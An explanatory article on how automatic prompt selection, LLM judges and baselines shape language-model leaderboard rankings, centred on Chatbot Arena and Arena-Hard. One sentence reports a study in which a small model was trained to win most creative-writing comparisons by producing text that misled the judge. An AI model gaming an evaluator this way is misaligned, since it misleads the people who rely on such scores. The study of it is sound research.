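# How automatic selection of test prompts shapes language model rankings

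## What prompt selection is and how it can reverse a ranking

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Researchers and developers compare models by giving them the same prompts, scoring the answers, and publishing the results as ranked tables, or leaderboards. The prompts usually come from a much larger collection, the prompt pool, such as everything visitors typed into a website over a year. The simplest way to choose them is uniform sampling, which gives every prompt in the pool the same chance of being picked. Many tests instead use a selection rule, which favours some prompts over others, typically because they look difficult or because they separate stronger models from weaker ones. Such a test measures how models do on the favoured prompts, so it can rank the models differently from a test on the whole pool.

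### How models are compared

Some prompts, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, have a right answer, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, so evaluators use pairwise comparison, in which they record which of two models' answers to the same prompt is better.

The best-known source of such comparisons is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The names appear only after the vote. The project had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. It later became a company called LMArena (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). In January 2026 it shortened its name to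 Arena and counted more than 5 million users a month.

Votes between two answers are more stable than grades because choosing the better answer needs no fixed standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters became harder to please, with the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rising by 1.71 percentage points a month. But they didn't change their minds about which model was better. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

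Human votes are slow to collect, so many tests use an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. Arena-Hard is a widely used example. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, built it by having a program score 200,000 Arena prompts against written criteria and keeping 500. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how the judge compares each model's answer with that of one fixed baseline model and returns one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. The judge sees every pair in both orders so that any preference for the first answer cancels out.

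In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran such a judge on the same Arena-Hard prompts and answers. The outcome changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Even so, three identical runs ranked one model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28, because several of its neighbours were within about two points of it. Leaderboard scores are close together, so a shift of a point or two from any cause can reorder neighbouring models.

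### Scores, intervals and rank correlations

Arena turns votes into a ranking with Bradley–Terry scores. Each model gets one strength number, and the difference between two models' numbers gives the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning a vote. A model that scores 0.2 higher than its opponent has about a 55% chance, and one that scores 1 higher has about a 73% chance. A program picks the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight the votes to make every pair count equally. This weighting does not change the mix of prompts.

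Any score from a finite test set depends partly on luck. The bootstrap measures how much. A program draws a new test set of the same size from the existing one, allowing repeats, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Yorke used 20,000 draws and kept all the judgments of each prompt together, while LMSYS used 100. The interval shows how much the score would vary across new sets of prompts chosen by the same selection rule. It doesn't show how the score would change under a different rule, so a biased test can have very narrow intervals.

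Researchers compare two whole rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Kendall's tau subtracts the number of model pairs in opposite order from the number in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. Both can be high even when the part of the ranking that readers care about changes. *BenchScope* (2026) removed one of six benchmarks from a combined leaderboard and got a tau of 0.946, which means that about 97% of pairs kept their order, but the leader dropped to fourth. Spearman's correlation also ignores uncertainty. When LMSYS compared MT-Bench, an older test, with Arena's votes, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 91.3%, but MT-Bench's confidence intervals were narrow enough to separate only 22.6% of the model pairs.

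### Why select prompts at all

Many of the prompts people type into a chatbot are poor tests. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 in *Who Defines "Best"?* and found over 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting. Users picked a winner in 79% of those cases even though the answers barely differed, so their choices look like noise. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry".

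Easy prompts also produce draws. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that 30–40% of the votes in three Arena datasets were draws, and that draws were 1.37 times as likely on the prompts that a language model had rated easiest. The gap between the two competing models' ratings made almost no difference to the likelihood of a draw. A draw on an easy prompt is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, and a test made up of such prompts yields mostly weak evidence.

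The topic of the prompts also matters a great deal. Chiang and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4's win rate was 96.7% on game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. Thirty prompts per topic are too few to order the topics in the middle of that range, but the gap between the two ends is far larger than chance would explain. By the usual formula for a proportion, it takes nearly 900 comparisons to distinguish a true win rate of 53.3% from 50%, but only about 18 if the true rate is 73.3%, which was GPT-4's rate on database queries.

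Those comparisons take money and time. Running Arena-Hard cost about $25 per model in 2024, and a human expert in the Arena study needed three to five minutes per pair. Tests in which models carry out long tasks cost far more. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, and running a top model once through a single benchmark can cost $2,829.

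These complaints lead to three different aims, which are easy to confuse because all of them end in a shorter list of prompts.

A test is saturated when strong models all score near the maximum, and one remedy is to make it harder. The selection rule here favours hard prompts. A prompt may count as hard because it meets written criteria for difficulty or because models did badly on it, and these two definitions can select different prompts.

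Separating models with fewer prompts requires discriminative prompts, on which stronger and weaker models reliably get different results. Hard prompts are not always discriminative. A prompt that every model fails does not separate any of them, while a fairly easy prompt may separate weak models very well.

A coreset is a small subset of a larger test, chosen to reproduce the full test's scores or ranking at lower cost. It has to represent the easy prompts as well as the hard ones, because both count in the full result. A changed ranking means that a coreset has failed, but it may be the intended result of a harder test. Improving a test set for one aim can also make it worse for another. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which cheaper test sets made results noisier from one training run to the next.

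### When selection changes the order

To measure how a selection rule affects a comparison of two models, let d(x) be model A's advantage over model B on prompt x. For questions with right answers, d(x) is A's chance of answering correctly minus B's. For pairwise votes, it is A's win rate minus 50 percentage points. The uniform gap is the average of d(x) over the pool of prompts, which is the result uniform sampling would give on average.

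Let w(x) be the frequency of prompt x in the selected set divided by its frequency under uniform sampling. A value of 2 means that the prompt turns up twice as often as it would by chance, and 0 means that the rule shuts it out. The average of w(x) over the pool is always 1, since extra weight on some prompts has to come from others. The selected gap is the average over the pool of w(x) times d(x). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so:

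selected gap = uniform gap + Cov(w, d)

The covariance is positive when the rule favours prompts where A's advantage is larger than usual, and negative when the rule favours prompts where it is smaller. The order reverses only when the covariance has the opposite sign to the uniform gap and is larger in magnitude.

The formula does not include question difficulty. Suppose A answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, and B answers 85% and 55%. Testing on hard questions instead of easy ones lowers both scores by 30 points, so A still leads by 5 points. However strongly a selection rule favors some questions, it cannot change the order if A's lead is the same on every kind of question.

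Suppose 70% of the prompts in a pool are everyday requests and 30% are technical. A beats B 55% of the time on the everyday prompts and 40% on the technical ones. A selection rule that favours difficult-looking prompts changes the mix to 20% everyday and 80% technical.

| | Everyday | Technical | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's win rate against B | 55% | 40% | |
| Mix under uniform sampling | 70% | 30% | 50.5% |
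| Mix after selection | 20% | 80% | 43% |
| w (selected ÷ uniform) | 0.29 | 2.67 | |

The uniform gap is half a point in A's favour. The covariance is −7.5 points, so the selected gap is −7 points and B leads, even though the answers and votes are the same. A's uniform lead was already fragile, since B draws level once technical prompts make up a third of the mix. If A had won 52% of the technical comparisons instead of 40%, the same selection would have lowered its overall win rate from 54.1% to 52.6%, and A would still have led.

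Selection also changes how certain the result looks. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval around the uniform result of 50.5% runs from roughly 46% to 55%, so the test can't distinguish the two models. The interval around the selected result of 43% runs from about 39% to 47%, which excludes a tie. The selected test therefore shows a clear winner, which is correct for technical-heavy use but wrong for the pool as a whole. Someone who recorded w(x) could recover the uniform result by reweighting, provided the rule didn't exclude any kind of prompt entirely.

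When there are more than two models, a program fits all their Bradley–Terry scores together. The identity then holds exactly for each pair's win rate but only approximately for the scores.

In survey statistics, Meng published a closely related identity in 2018. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) gives the error of a sample mean as the product of three factors: the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome, the square root of (N − n)/n, and the standard deviation of the outcome. Here N is the size of the pool and n the size of the sample. The formula follows from the covariance identity when each prompt is either included or excluded. The middle factor is large when a small set comes from a big pool. For 500 prompts out of 200,000, the proportions of Arena-Hard, it is about 20. If each win counts as +1 and each loss as −1, the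 standard deviation for two evenly matched models is 1. A correlation of 0.01 between selection and A's wins then shifts the gap by 0.2, enough to turn an even contest into 60 to 40. Random sampling keeps the correlation much smaller. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates the result that it is around one over the square root of N, which is about 0.002 for this pool.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, consider only difficulty and prove a condition under which no reversal can occur. They place every question on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Suppose A's advantage changes by at most L per unit of that scale, and let W be the average distance the benchmark's questions would have to move along it to match the intended mix. The gap between the models on the benchmark then differs from the gap on the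 intended mix by at most L times W, so the ranking cannot reverse if the gap on the intended mix is larger than that.

Sun and colleagues computed W for 25 benchmarks, taking an even spread over the difficulty scale as the intended mix. This differs from sampling uniformly from a pool, whose prompts may be concentrated at the easy end. Ten benchmarks had a W of at least 0.10, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, had 0.164. If the advantage can change by up to 50 points between the easiest and the hardest questions, the guarantee for MATH-500 covers only gaps above 8.2 points. This is a worst case, and the ranking may well hold for smaller gaps. But neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often separated by much less than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

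### How much relative advantages vary in practice

The choice of prompts matters because one model's lead over another varies by subject. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports results for 15 openly available models on about 33,000 English questions from existing benchmarks, sorted by subject. Between the science ranking and the art and sports ranking, 29.5% of model pairs swapped places. Less extreme changes in the mix of subjects had smaller effects. When the researchers drew sets of 1,000 questions under four sampling schemes, including random sampling and one that copied Arena's mix of subjects, a model's accuracy changed by 3.39 points on average from one scheme to another, and the leaderboard stayed broadly the same.

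Human votes show the same unevenness. In the Arena data that Jung and colleagues studied, none of the eight Claude models from Anthropic ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five on prompts about processing and analysing data. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, so the pool leans towards what developers ask, and a uniform sample from it leans the same way.

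Reversals are most likely when the uniform gap is small, because a small covariance is then enough to cause one. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examines models whose scores often differ by less than one percentage point. The study identified questions that favour some families of models over others of equal ability, rebuilt the benchmark from questions with little such bias, and compared the results with those from a matched random subset. Some near-ties reversed, but no family gained consistently across benchmarks.

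## Scoring prompts against written criteria

One way to find hard prompts is to list what makes a request demanding and have a language model check each prompt against the list. BenchBuilder, the program that produced Arena-Hard, selected prompts this way, without using any model's answers to them. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

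### From 200,000 prompts to 500

Before scoring, the researchers removed duplicates, non-English prompts, and conversations with more than one turn. This left about 75,000 of the 200,000 prompts.

To sort the rest by topic, an OpenAI embedding model converted each prompt into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning. UMAP then shortened the lists while keeping similar ones close together, and HDBSCAN grouped those that were densely packed into just over 4,000 topic clusters, which averaged fewer than 20 prompts each. GPT-4-Turbo summarised each cluster's topic. The clusters range from "Python Game Development" to "Flirty Texting Strategies".

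A language model then checked each prompt against seven criteria. Prompts received one point for each criterion they met, for a score from 0 to 7.

| Criterion | What the annotator has to decide |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Does the prompt ask for a definite, unambiguous output? |
| Domain knowledge | Does it test knowledge of a particular field? |
| Complexity | Does it have several parts, variables or layers? |
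| Problem-solving | Does the model have to analyse a problem and work out a solution? |
| Creativity | Does it need a creative approach? |
| Technical accuracy | Does the answer have to be technically precise and correct? |
| Real-world application | Does it relate to practical use? |

The researchers scored the prompts in two passes, first with GPT-3.5-Turbo and then with the more expensive GPT-4-Turbo. After the first pass, they dropped every prompt that scored below 5 and every prompt in a cluster that averaged below 3. Only 33.8% of prompts scored 5 or more, so at most about 25,000 of the 75,000 prompts remained for GPT-4-Turbo to score. According to the instructions published with the *BenchBuilder* code, a prompt was kept after the second pass only if its score and its cluster's average were both at least 6.

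The published accounts of these thresholds differ. LMSYS's April 2024 post mentions only one cluster threshold, an average of 6, and reports that 250 clusters met it, each supplying two random prompts. The June 2024 paper adds the earlier threshold of 3 and reports more than 500 surviving clusters. The two thresholds are compatible if they apply to different passes, as in the code's instructions, but the cluster counts still conflict. The example command in those instructions also pairs a prompt threshold of 6 with a cluster threshold of 3, so anyone who copies it gets a looser selection than the one described for Arena-Hard.

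Two of the paper's examples show how the rules work. "Yo, what up my brother" meets none of the criteria and belongs to a cluster of greetings that averages 2.7, so it fails both tests in the first round. Another user asked for a program that counts the faces in every frame of a video and displays the number. That request meets all seven criteria, which only 0.2% of the 75,000 prompts did, and its image-processing cluster averages 5.5, so it easily passes the first round. An average of 5.5 would be too low for the second round, but GPT-4-Turbo scores the prompts again, and losing its weakest prompts raises the cluster's average. If the cluster passes, the prompt still has to be picked in the random draw.

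Drawing equally from every cluster changes the mix of prompts a second time. A cluster of 8 prompts supplies as many as a cluster of 800, so each prompt in the smaller cluster is 100 times as likely to be selected. This keeps a few popular topics from filling the benchmark, but the mix no longer follows what users ask most often. Prompts in other languages and longer conversations cannot be selected.

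### Checking the scores

The final selection depends on GPT-4-Turbo's scores, so Li and colleagues checked its labels on 200 random prompts. They treated the majority view of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro as correct, and GPT-4-Turbo agreed with it 85.6% of the time. That figure presumably covers the 1,400 separate labels, seven per prompt, because no whole number of prompts out of 200 gives 85.6%. If so, GPT-4-Turbo disagreed with the majority on about one label per prompt on average. That is a lot when the threshold is 6 out of 7, because a single label can decide whether a prompt is selected.

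All four models read the same text and applied the same criteria, so their agreement shows that the criteria are clear enough to apply fairly consistently, but not that high-scoring prompts are difficult to answer.

In a second test, the researchers drew 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7 and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of three pairs of models: GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b, Claude 3 Sonnet against the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and Mistral Large against Mixtral. In all three pairs, the stronger model won more often as the score rose. They grouped the scores into four bands, so each win rate is based on about 100 prompts and has a margin of error of up to 10 points. That is enough to show that win rates rise from the lowest band to the highest, but not that they rise from each band to the next.

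This is the best evidence that the score tracks something useful. On these pairs, choosing high-scoring prompts widened the leading model's lead, which makes the order easier to detect. But the test included no closely matched pairs, where the order is most likely to reverse.

### The judge and the baseline

The first version of the benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1, compares every model with GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and the default judge is a version of GPT-4-Turbo. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt before assessing the two models' answers. It checks them first for mistakes, then for helpfulness, relevance and concision, and finally for creativity and missing information. With 500 prompts judged in both orders, each model gets 1,000 verdicts. A strong preference counts as three wins and a slight one as one, as Yorke explains, so a model loses more for a serious error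 than for a slightly weaker answer. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the verdicts into a win rate against GPT-4-0314.

Changing the judge alone can reorder models. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus and kept the prompts and answers the same, the three Claude models gained between 11 and 17 points. Yi-34B, an openly available model, gained 23.5. GPT-4-0613 lost 7.3 points and fell behind GPT-3.5. The new ranking also matched Arena's human votes less well, with confidence agreement falling from 89.1% to 66.7%. This measure adds a point for every pair of models that both rankings confidently put in the same order, subtracts one for every pair they confidently put in opposite orders, and divides the total by the number of pairs. How well a ranking matches human votes therefore can't be attributed to prompt selection alone, because it also depends on the judge.

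A fixed baseline also goes out of date. Once most new models beat it about 90% of the time, their scores crowd together. By the Bradley–Terry formula, detecting the same difference in strength then takes about 2.8 times as many prompts as it does at a win rate around 50%. Scores can crowd together well before that. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists average judge scores for 72 models on v0.1. OpenAI's o1-mini leads with 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models in third, fourth and fifth place are only 0.002 apart.

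Version 2.0, released in 2025, changed the prompts, the baseline and the judge. It has 500 hard prompts, which Yorke counts as 253 coding and 247 mathematics prompts, and 250 creative-writing prompts. The baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini for the hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The official judge is Gemini 2.5, with a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. GPT-4.1 is the alternative for people who use OpenAI's models.

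The newer set-up is still sensitive to the judge. Yorke compared GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini and found that replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge changed the overall score by 0.18 points, while replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by about 4. Asking GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, and dropping several other instructions, also lowered the score by about 4 points. A 4-point drop is twice the gap between GPT-4.1 mini and several of its neighbours on the leaderboard.

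### Other pools and other annotators

BenchBuilder can use prompts from outside Arena and annotators other than OpenAI's models. Its developers ran it on WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and kept 250 prompts. These reproduced an established ranking of ten models far better than a random set did. For Arena's Hard Prompts leaderboard, the team used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the annotator, a model that anyone can download and run.

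Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, still sorted prompts by topic but dropped the seven criteria. They wanted more prompts on subjects such as law and medicine, as well as prompts in languages other than English, which Arena-Hard leaves out. They labelled a small set of prompts by hand. A program then compared each prompt in a larger collection with the 40 most similar labelled prompts and gave it the category that fitted best, or "general" if those 40 were too mixed. The researchers drew 100 prompts from each category, removed nonsense and very long texts by hand, and added prompts to categories that had become too small. The final set has 1,573 prompts in 14 categories of roughly equal size.

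The judge's instructions also had to change. When a prompt called for an answer in Hungarian, the judge could prefer a detailed answer in English to a short one in Hungarian. On coding prompts, it tended to reward long explanations over better code. The more varied prompts exposed faults in the judge that an all-English test would have hidden.

Raju and colleagues compared their set with Arena-Hard on ten models. Separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap, was 84.4% on their set and 80% on Arena-Hard. Ten models make only 45 pairs, so the difference is two pairs. Confidence agreement with Arena differed somewhat more, at 84.4% against 75.5%. They also report a Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking of 0.915 for their set and only 0.187 for Arena-Hard. The 0.187 looks like a mistake, because 75.5% agreement means at least three quarters of the pairs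 are in Arena's order, which should produce a much stronger correlation.

The categories are more useful for finding a model's broad strengths than for ranking close competitors. Within a single category of about 100 prompts, separability by win rate was between 69% and 78%.

### How researchers use Arena-Hard in 2026

Several 2026 papers use Arena-Hard to test new training methods, often with changes. *SPARD* (2026) uses the creative-writing prompts with GPT-4o as judge and OpenAI's o1 as baseline. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) drops the baseline and has a judge grade each answer from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language. *EnGRICH* (2026), which is about training models to evaluate answers, keeps the original instructions for pairwise judging. EvalScope is a widely available testing toolkit, and its *Arena Hard* documentation still specifies the older v0.1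 prompts with a GPT-4-Turbo judge from 2023. Two scores labelled Arena-Hard may therefore come from different prompts, judges, baselines and scales, so comparing them requires checking these details first.

*SPARD* and LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* page, an independent tracker of results, both report a 98.6% correlation with human rankings for the newer benchmark. Li and colleagues reported that figure for the original 500 prompts, in the 2025 conference version of the BenchBuilder paper. It isn't evidence about the version 2.0 prompts, and still less about the creative-writing part, which uses a different judge and baseline.

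It is harder to tell whether version 2.0 still separates current models. In mid-2026 LLM Stats listed scores for 16 models, with a best of 86.2% and an average of 66.1%, so even the best model had room to improve. But the ranking may still be unreliable. In Yorke's identical reruns, GPT-4.1 mini moved between 7th and 11th place, which suggests that scores in the middle of the table are too close to rank models individually. Yorke tested models from 2025, so the results don't show how well the benchmark separates the strongest models released since.

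A model can also score highly by exploiting the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons by producing text that misled the judge.

### What the wording of a prompt leaves out

BenchBuilder selects Arena-Hard's prompts for meeting written criteria. Its developers measured separability afterwards, so *SPARD* is mistaken in describing the prompts as "selected for their high separability". The annotator is given only the prompt, so it can judge how demanding the request looks but has no information about how models do on it.

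One of the paper's examples meets six of the seven criteria, all except creativity, yet needs only two formulas from a school textbook. An aeroplane weighing 50,000 kg and moving at 60 metres per second accelerates at 5 metres per second squared for 600 metres, and the user wants its final speed and the force on it. The speed is √(60² + 2 × 5 × 600), or about 98 metres per second, and the force is 50,000 × 5 = 250,000 newtons. Two models that know the formulas will both get it right, so the prompt won't separate them. Even a question that needs a single fact, who was president of the United States in 1975, meets four criteria.

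This is partly because several criteria have little to do with difficulty. A prompt gets one point for relating to practical use and one for being specific, the same as it gets for requiring the model to solve a problem. Li and colleagues call the total a quality score, which is more accurate than calling it a difficulty score.

Written criteria can also exclude prompts that models often get wrong. Many models in 2024 miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because language models process text in pieces larger than a letter. Nothing in the wording of that question marks it as hard, so an annotator looking for complexity or domain knowledge would have no reason to keep it.

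A prompt's score also stays the same as models improve. In 2024, the gap between GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b was wider on high-scoring prompts. If two newer models can both solve those prompts, the prompts no longer separate them, but the annotator would still give the same scores. A benchmark built this way needs new prompts from time to time, and the criteria can't show when to add them.

In Yorke's runs, some prompts in version 2.0 gave much more dependable results than others, although all of them had been selected for a set meant to be hard. With the default instructions, the judge's verdicts for GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini came out as a tie on 18.5% of the hard prompts. When the judge ran again with nothing changed, the outcome switched on 43% of the prompts where the two models had tied, but on only about 5% of those with the widest margins. The dependable prompts might well be different for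 another pair of models, and a score based on wording alone can't capture that either.

*AutoBencher*, a system first released in 2024, also starts from written goals but checks them against models' answers. A language model proposes topics and writes questions with answers for each. The program measures how hard the questions are and whether they produce an unfamiliar pattern of results, combines these and other measures into a weighted sum, and searches for topics that raise it. AutoBencher created about 4,000 examples in six areas. Gemini Pro, one of the strongest models on existing history benchmarks, did worse on questions about the Permian extinction and Fordism than some much smaller models, including Mistral-7B. An annotator could not have predicted this from reading the questions. But a search that rewards unfamiliar results tends to find reversals, and a reversal on two narrow topics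 does not mean that Gemini Pro is worse at history overall.

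## Testing a selected set against a random one

A program that selects prompts is useful only if its selection works better than the same number of prompts drawn at random. Li and colleagues tested this for BenchBuilder by comparing how well selected and random prompts reproduced the ranking from Arena's human votes, using rank correlation and three other measures.

### Three measures

A test separates two models if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap:

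separability = pairs the test separates ÷ all pairs

Confidence agreement also takes account of the order:

confidence agreement = (pairs confidently in the reference's order − pairs confidently in the opposite order) ÷ pairs the reference separates

The published definitions of agreement differ on the divisor. LMSYS counts only the pairs that the reference ranking separates, while the later paper describes an average over all pairs. The published figures fit only the LMSYS definition. MT-Bench, for example, has an agreement of 26.1% and a separability of 22.6%, which would be impossible if both were shares of all pairs, because a test can't confidently agree on more pairs than it separates.

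The pair rank Brier score treats the test as a forecast. For each pair of models, the bootstrap gives a probability p that the first model is better. The outcome o is 1 if the reference ranks that model higher and 0 otherwise.

Brier score = average of (p − o)² over all pairs

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave even odds on every pair would score 0.25, and one who was certain and wrong every time would score 1.

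Suppose human voters rank four models in the order A, B, C, D, with enough votes to tell every pair apart except B and C. On a test, A scores 60, B 52, C 43 and D 50, each with an interval of plus or minus 3 points.

| Pair | Test result | Counts towards agreement | p for the model voters prefer | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A ahead by 8, separated | +1 | over 0.99 | 0.00 |
| A and C | A ahead by 17, separated | +1 | over 0.99 | 0.00 |
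| A and D | A ahead by 10, separated | +1 | over 0.99 | 0.00 |
| B and C | B ahead by 9, separated | not counted | over 0.99 | 0.00 |
| B and D | B ahead by 2, not separated | 0 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| C and D | D ahead by 7, separated | −1 | under 0.01 | 1.00 |

Separability is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Agreement is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The Brier score is 0.17, and nearly all of it comes from the confident mistake about C and D.

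If C had scored 49 instead, the test would still rank D above C, but no longer with confidence. Separability would fall to 50%, but agreement would rise to 60% and the Brier score would halve to 0.08. The test would then separate fewer models but better reflect what voters think.

### 500 selected prompts against 500 random ones

In the main comparison, Li and colleagues ranked 20 models on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and on two sets of 500 drawn at random from the 75,000 cleaned Arena prompts. The judge saw each pair of answers only once, with the baseline's answer first, so any preference for the first answer would have favored the baseline.

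| Prompts | Confidence agreement | Separability | Spearman | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 84.2% | 80.5% | 94.7% | 0.069 |
| Random set 1 | 57.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% | 0.215 |
| Random set 2 | 66.1% | 76.3% | 72.5% | 0.162 |

The gain in separability is modest. Twenty models make 190 pairs. Arena-Hard separated 153 of them, while the two random sets separated 142 and 145. The gain in agreement is much larger, at 18 to 27 percentage points. The first random set's Brier score is not far below 0.25, the score that would result from assigning even odds to every pair.

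The random sets separated nearly as many pairs of models as the selected set, but they disagreed with the human votes more often. Those votes separate about 163 of the 190 pairs. Given the agreement figures, the first random set must have confidently reversed at least about 11 of those 163, while Arena-Hard reversed at most about 8.

The gap is unlikely to be due to luck in drawing the random prompts. The two random sets differ from each other by 8.6 points of agreement, and the better one is still 18 points behind Arena-Hard. Two draws is a small sample, but the researchers found the same pattern two more times.

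The first of these used WildChat. The 250 selected prompts had 88.6% agreement and 86.7% separability, compared with 36.4% and 75.6% for 250 random prompts. These percentages are consistent with ten models, which form 45 pairs, and a reference that separates 44 of those pairs. If that is right, the selected set ordered 39 pairs with confidence, all correctly, while the random set ordered 34 with confidence, 9 of them incorrectly.

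The second comparison used Llama-3-70B instead of GPT-4-Turbo to score the prompts, which cut the estimated cost from $500 to $45. On ten models, agreement was 86.0% for the resulting set, against 55.8% and 58.1% for two random sets. Separability was 84.4%, against 68.9% and 64.4% for the random sets, a larger gain than in the main comparison. The original Arena-Hard prompts did slightly better on the same ten models, with 88.4% agreement. LMSYS had warned that the language models used to select the prompts might bias the selection. The gain with Llama-3-70B makes it unlikely that the improvement depends on having the same model choose the prompts and judge the answers.

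None of these comparisons shows which part of the selection caused the difference in results. BenchBuilder keeps prompts that meet the written criteria and draws equally from many topics, while the random sets were drawn without either step. A third set, drawn equally from every topic without using the criteria, would have distinguished the two effects.

### Why harder prompts might match human votes better

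The result is surprising, because the reference ranking comes from votes on all prompts from Arena's English-speaking users. A random sample of those prompts should reproduce that ranking, apart from sampling error, and a selected sample should distort it.

Random sampling works with human voters. LMSYS drew 20,000 human votes at random and got a Brier score of 0.08, about as good as Arena-Hard's. The comparison favors the human votes, because they are part of the reference and there are about 2,000 of them per model. But a smaller sample should mainly make a test less certain, and the random prompts with an LLM judge produced confident errors, so the judge is the more likely cause of those errors.

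Perhaps LLM judges are noisier on easy prompts, where two good answers may hardly differ. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that judges favored one position more strongly on open questions, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics and coding. In Yorke's reruns, ties were also the verdicts that changed most often.

However, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives little support to the idea that judges in general are less consistent on easier material. It measured how often judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, both on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions whose answers are objectively right or wrong. The median rate across 16 judges rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's tripled, though two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were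 more consistent on JudgeBench. The comparison is imperfect because MT-Bench contains few prompts as trivial as a greeting.

Noise also doesn't explain why the random sets separated so many pairs, because an erratic judge would produce wide intervals. To reverse pairs confidently, a judge has to favor the same kind of answer on many prompts, such as long or heavily formatted ones.

Style can sway the judge that Arena-Hard used. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. They measured this on the hard prompts, so using hard prompts doesn't prevent the problem. To show that style explains the poor results on random prompts, someone would have to find a larger effect on those prompts.

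Length may also affect newer judges less. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of 21 judges, although they used only one set of instructions. Human voters also respond to form. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model only on the surface form of answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge that favors the same style as people will agree with them more often, whether or not answers in that style are better.

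Harder prompts could also help by widening the gaps between models, even if the judge is equally biased on easy and hard prompts. Suppose the judge always gives model B 4 undeserved points. If model A's true lead is 3 points on easy prompts, B comes out ahead, but if A's lead grows to 10 points on hard prompts, A still wins by 6. This explanation fits the finding that high-scoring prompts widened the stronger model's lead in all three pairs that Li and colleagues tried.

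*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) gives some support for this from mathematics problems. When only one of two answers was right, judges picked it more often if it came from the stronger model. The gap between the two models' abilities explained over 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy. The study suggests that strong models write convincingly even when they are wrong, which misleads judges. A judge misled this way could make many mistakes on individual prompts and still rank clearly unequal models correctly.

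Widening gaps seem to be the simpler explanation, but the evidence doesn't rule out that the judge performs worse on easy prompts, and both could be true.

### What the 98.6% figure compares

The best-known result for Arena-Hard is a 98.6% correlation with human preferences. That figure comes from comparing it with Arena's Hard Prompts ranking, which includes only votes on prompts that were selected the same way as Arena-Hard's, using a language model's scores on the same seven criteria.

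Both sides of the comparison also adjust for style. The adjustment adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula that account for differences in answer length and in the use of headings, bold text and lists. Fitting the formula estimates the effect of each difference along with the models' scores, so a model gets less credit for a win that its style could explain.

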